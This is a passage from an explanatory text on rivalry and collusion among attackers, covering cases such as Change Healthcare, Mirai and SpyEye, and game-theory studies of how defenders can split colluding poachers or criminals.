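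Attackers who work together sometimes cheat each other. After criminals attacked the American payments company Change Healthcare in February 2024, its owner paid a ransom of $22 million. The attacker who had broken in complained that the gang that supplied the ransomware had kept all the money, including the attacker's share. The quarrel also left the victim facing a second demand, as another gang threatened to publish the same stolen data unless the company paid again.

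### Attackers who evict their rivals

Some attackers remove rivals' malware from the machines they capture. Mirai, a malicious program that took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016, deleted competing malware and closed routes that other attackers could have used. In 2010 the makers of SpyEye, a program for stealing bank passwords, added a feature that removed its competitor Zeus. Later that year the author of Zeus reportedly handed the program over to SpyEye's author, which ended the rivalry.

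Attackers have the most reason to evict each other when they want something they can't fully share. Mirai's operators used captured devices to flood websites with traffic, and two intruders cannot both use a device's full capacity. A group that mines cryptocurrency on hijacked computers has the same reason to remove competitors. Spies can copy the same files, so they have less reason to evict each other as long as none of them attracts attention.

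A careful intruder may therefore evict a careless one to avoid discovery. In January 2020 the security firm FireEye found an intruder removing cryptocurrency miners from Citrix network devices and blocking other attackers from using the same flaw, while keeping a secret way in. At the detection rates used earlier, 20% a week for a careless attacker and 1% for a careful one, eviction would extend the careful intruder's average stay from just under five weeks to 100 weeks.

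When one attacker evicts another, the owner has one fewer intruder but loses the warning that would have exposed the one that remains. The eviction protects the owner from later intruders only while the remaining attacker keeps them out, and that attacker may still steal data or sell its access.

Anonymous had to persuade volunteers to join its attacks, but an attacker who controls enough captured devices can order them all to attack at once. Evicting rivals from these devices therefore divides the attackers, but it can also help one of them gain enough devices to succeed alone.

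### Dividing the attackers on purpose

*Coalitional security games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) cites growing evidence that terrorists and hackers communicate extensively and form coalitions, although most models treated them as independent. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) describes poachers who share storage and transport, and drug traffickers who help one another reach distant markets. Defenders sometimes try to turn attackers against each other.

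In *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries* (2016), Gholami and colleagues model two poachers who hunt in separate halves of a park. The poachers can work alone or, if both agree, collude and split everything equally. Collusion adds a bonus, ε, for each successful hunt. The rangers choose how to divide their patrols before the poachers decide.

The rangers can break up the partnership by guarding one half of the park more heavily. The poacher in the other half then expects to do so well alone that sharing isn't worth the bonus. Let k₁ and k₂ be what the favoured and disadvantaged poachers expect to earn alone. If the patrols stop half of all hunts, the two bonuses are worth ε in total on average. The favoured poacher should refuse to collude if

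k₁ > (k₁ + k₂ + ε)/2

or, in other words, if k₁ − k₂ is greater than ε. If the bonus is one animal, a poacher who expects three animals alone should refuse a partner who expects 1.5, because half of their joint total would be only 2.75. The same poacher should accept a partner who expects 2.5, because half of that total would be 3.25. Gholami and colleagues show that a difference of 2ε is always enough to break up the partnership. A smaller one will do if the park has more patrols, since fewer hunts then earn the bonus.

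They tested this with volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each volunteer played a poacher hunting hippos in nine squares of a park, could see the risk in every square and chose whether to collude with an anonymous partner. The researchers used two maps with different distributions of hippos. They calculated that, with a bonus of 1, perfectly rational poachers would stop colluding once the difference between k₁ and k₂ reached 0.9 on one map and 0.8 on the other.

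The volunteers did not suddenly stop colluding at those points. Favoured players became less willing to collude as the difference grew from 0 to 3, while disadvantaged players remained willing throughout. The rangers' losses fell gradually and were lowest at a greater imbalance than the theory predicted. Gholami and colleagues draw one possible explanation from research on fairness, which is that people dislike unequal results even when they benefit. Some favoured players may therefore have accepted a worse deal to get an equal split.

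*Imbalanced Collusive Security Games* (Ou, Tambe and colleagues, 2018) continued this work with 1,800 volunteers and let one attacker's targets be worth more than the other's. If attackers are modelled as perfectly rational, the defender's best strategy is always to break up the collusion. Under the paper's model of real behaviour, this is best only when the attackers' rewards are unequal. When the rewards are equal, collusion is so hard to prevent that the defender should concentrate on limiting the damage.

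The experiments probably make collusion look easier than it is among criminals. Players who agreed to share could not back out, whereas the gang in the Change Healthcare case apparently broke its promise. The volunteers also risked only a small payment, while criminals who trust the wrong partner may go to prison.

A software company cannot easily copy the rangers' method, because two attackers with the same exploit can reach the same machines. The police have more opportunities. When they took over the website of the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, they used it to hint that the gang's leader had been in contact with them. Even a false suspicion that someone is talking to the police could make criminals less willing to work together.

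### When disunity protects targets

Attackers' difficulty coordinating protects a target most reliably when none of them can succeed alone. In the simple currency model, it saves every target with a strength between 1 − c and 1. The protection weakens if a public report convinces attackers that others will join, or if one attacker becomes large enough to need little help. It gives almost no protection to a company whose servers have a flaw that one hacker can exploit alone.

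That company benefits from attackers' lack of coordination only if someone gives a warning and owners act on it before the other attackers strike. Suppose five groups have the same exploit and each is ready to attack a different 20 of the 100 exposed companies. If they strike together, they hit all 100. If one group strikes early and the other four need a day to respond, automatic updates that reach 90% of the remaining companies in that time would limit the number of victims to 28. If owners instead take a median of 43 days to install the patch, as in Verizon's data, only about one of the 80 remaining companies would be protected in time, and the groups would still hit about 99.

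When attackers don't coordinate, targets may also have less time before an attack. If the group that finds one victim a week has no rivals, it waits until week 10, and there is a 63% chance that somebody will close the window before then, so that no target is attacked. Rivals are less likely to wait that long. Their early attacks are smaller because they have had less time to prepare, but an attack is more likely to happen. Targets are better off facing rivals if the first attack leads to quick repairs, and worse off if its main effect is that more attackers learn where to look.
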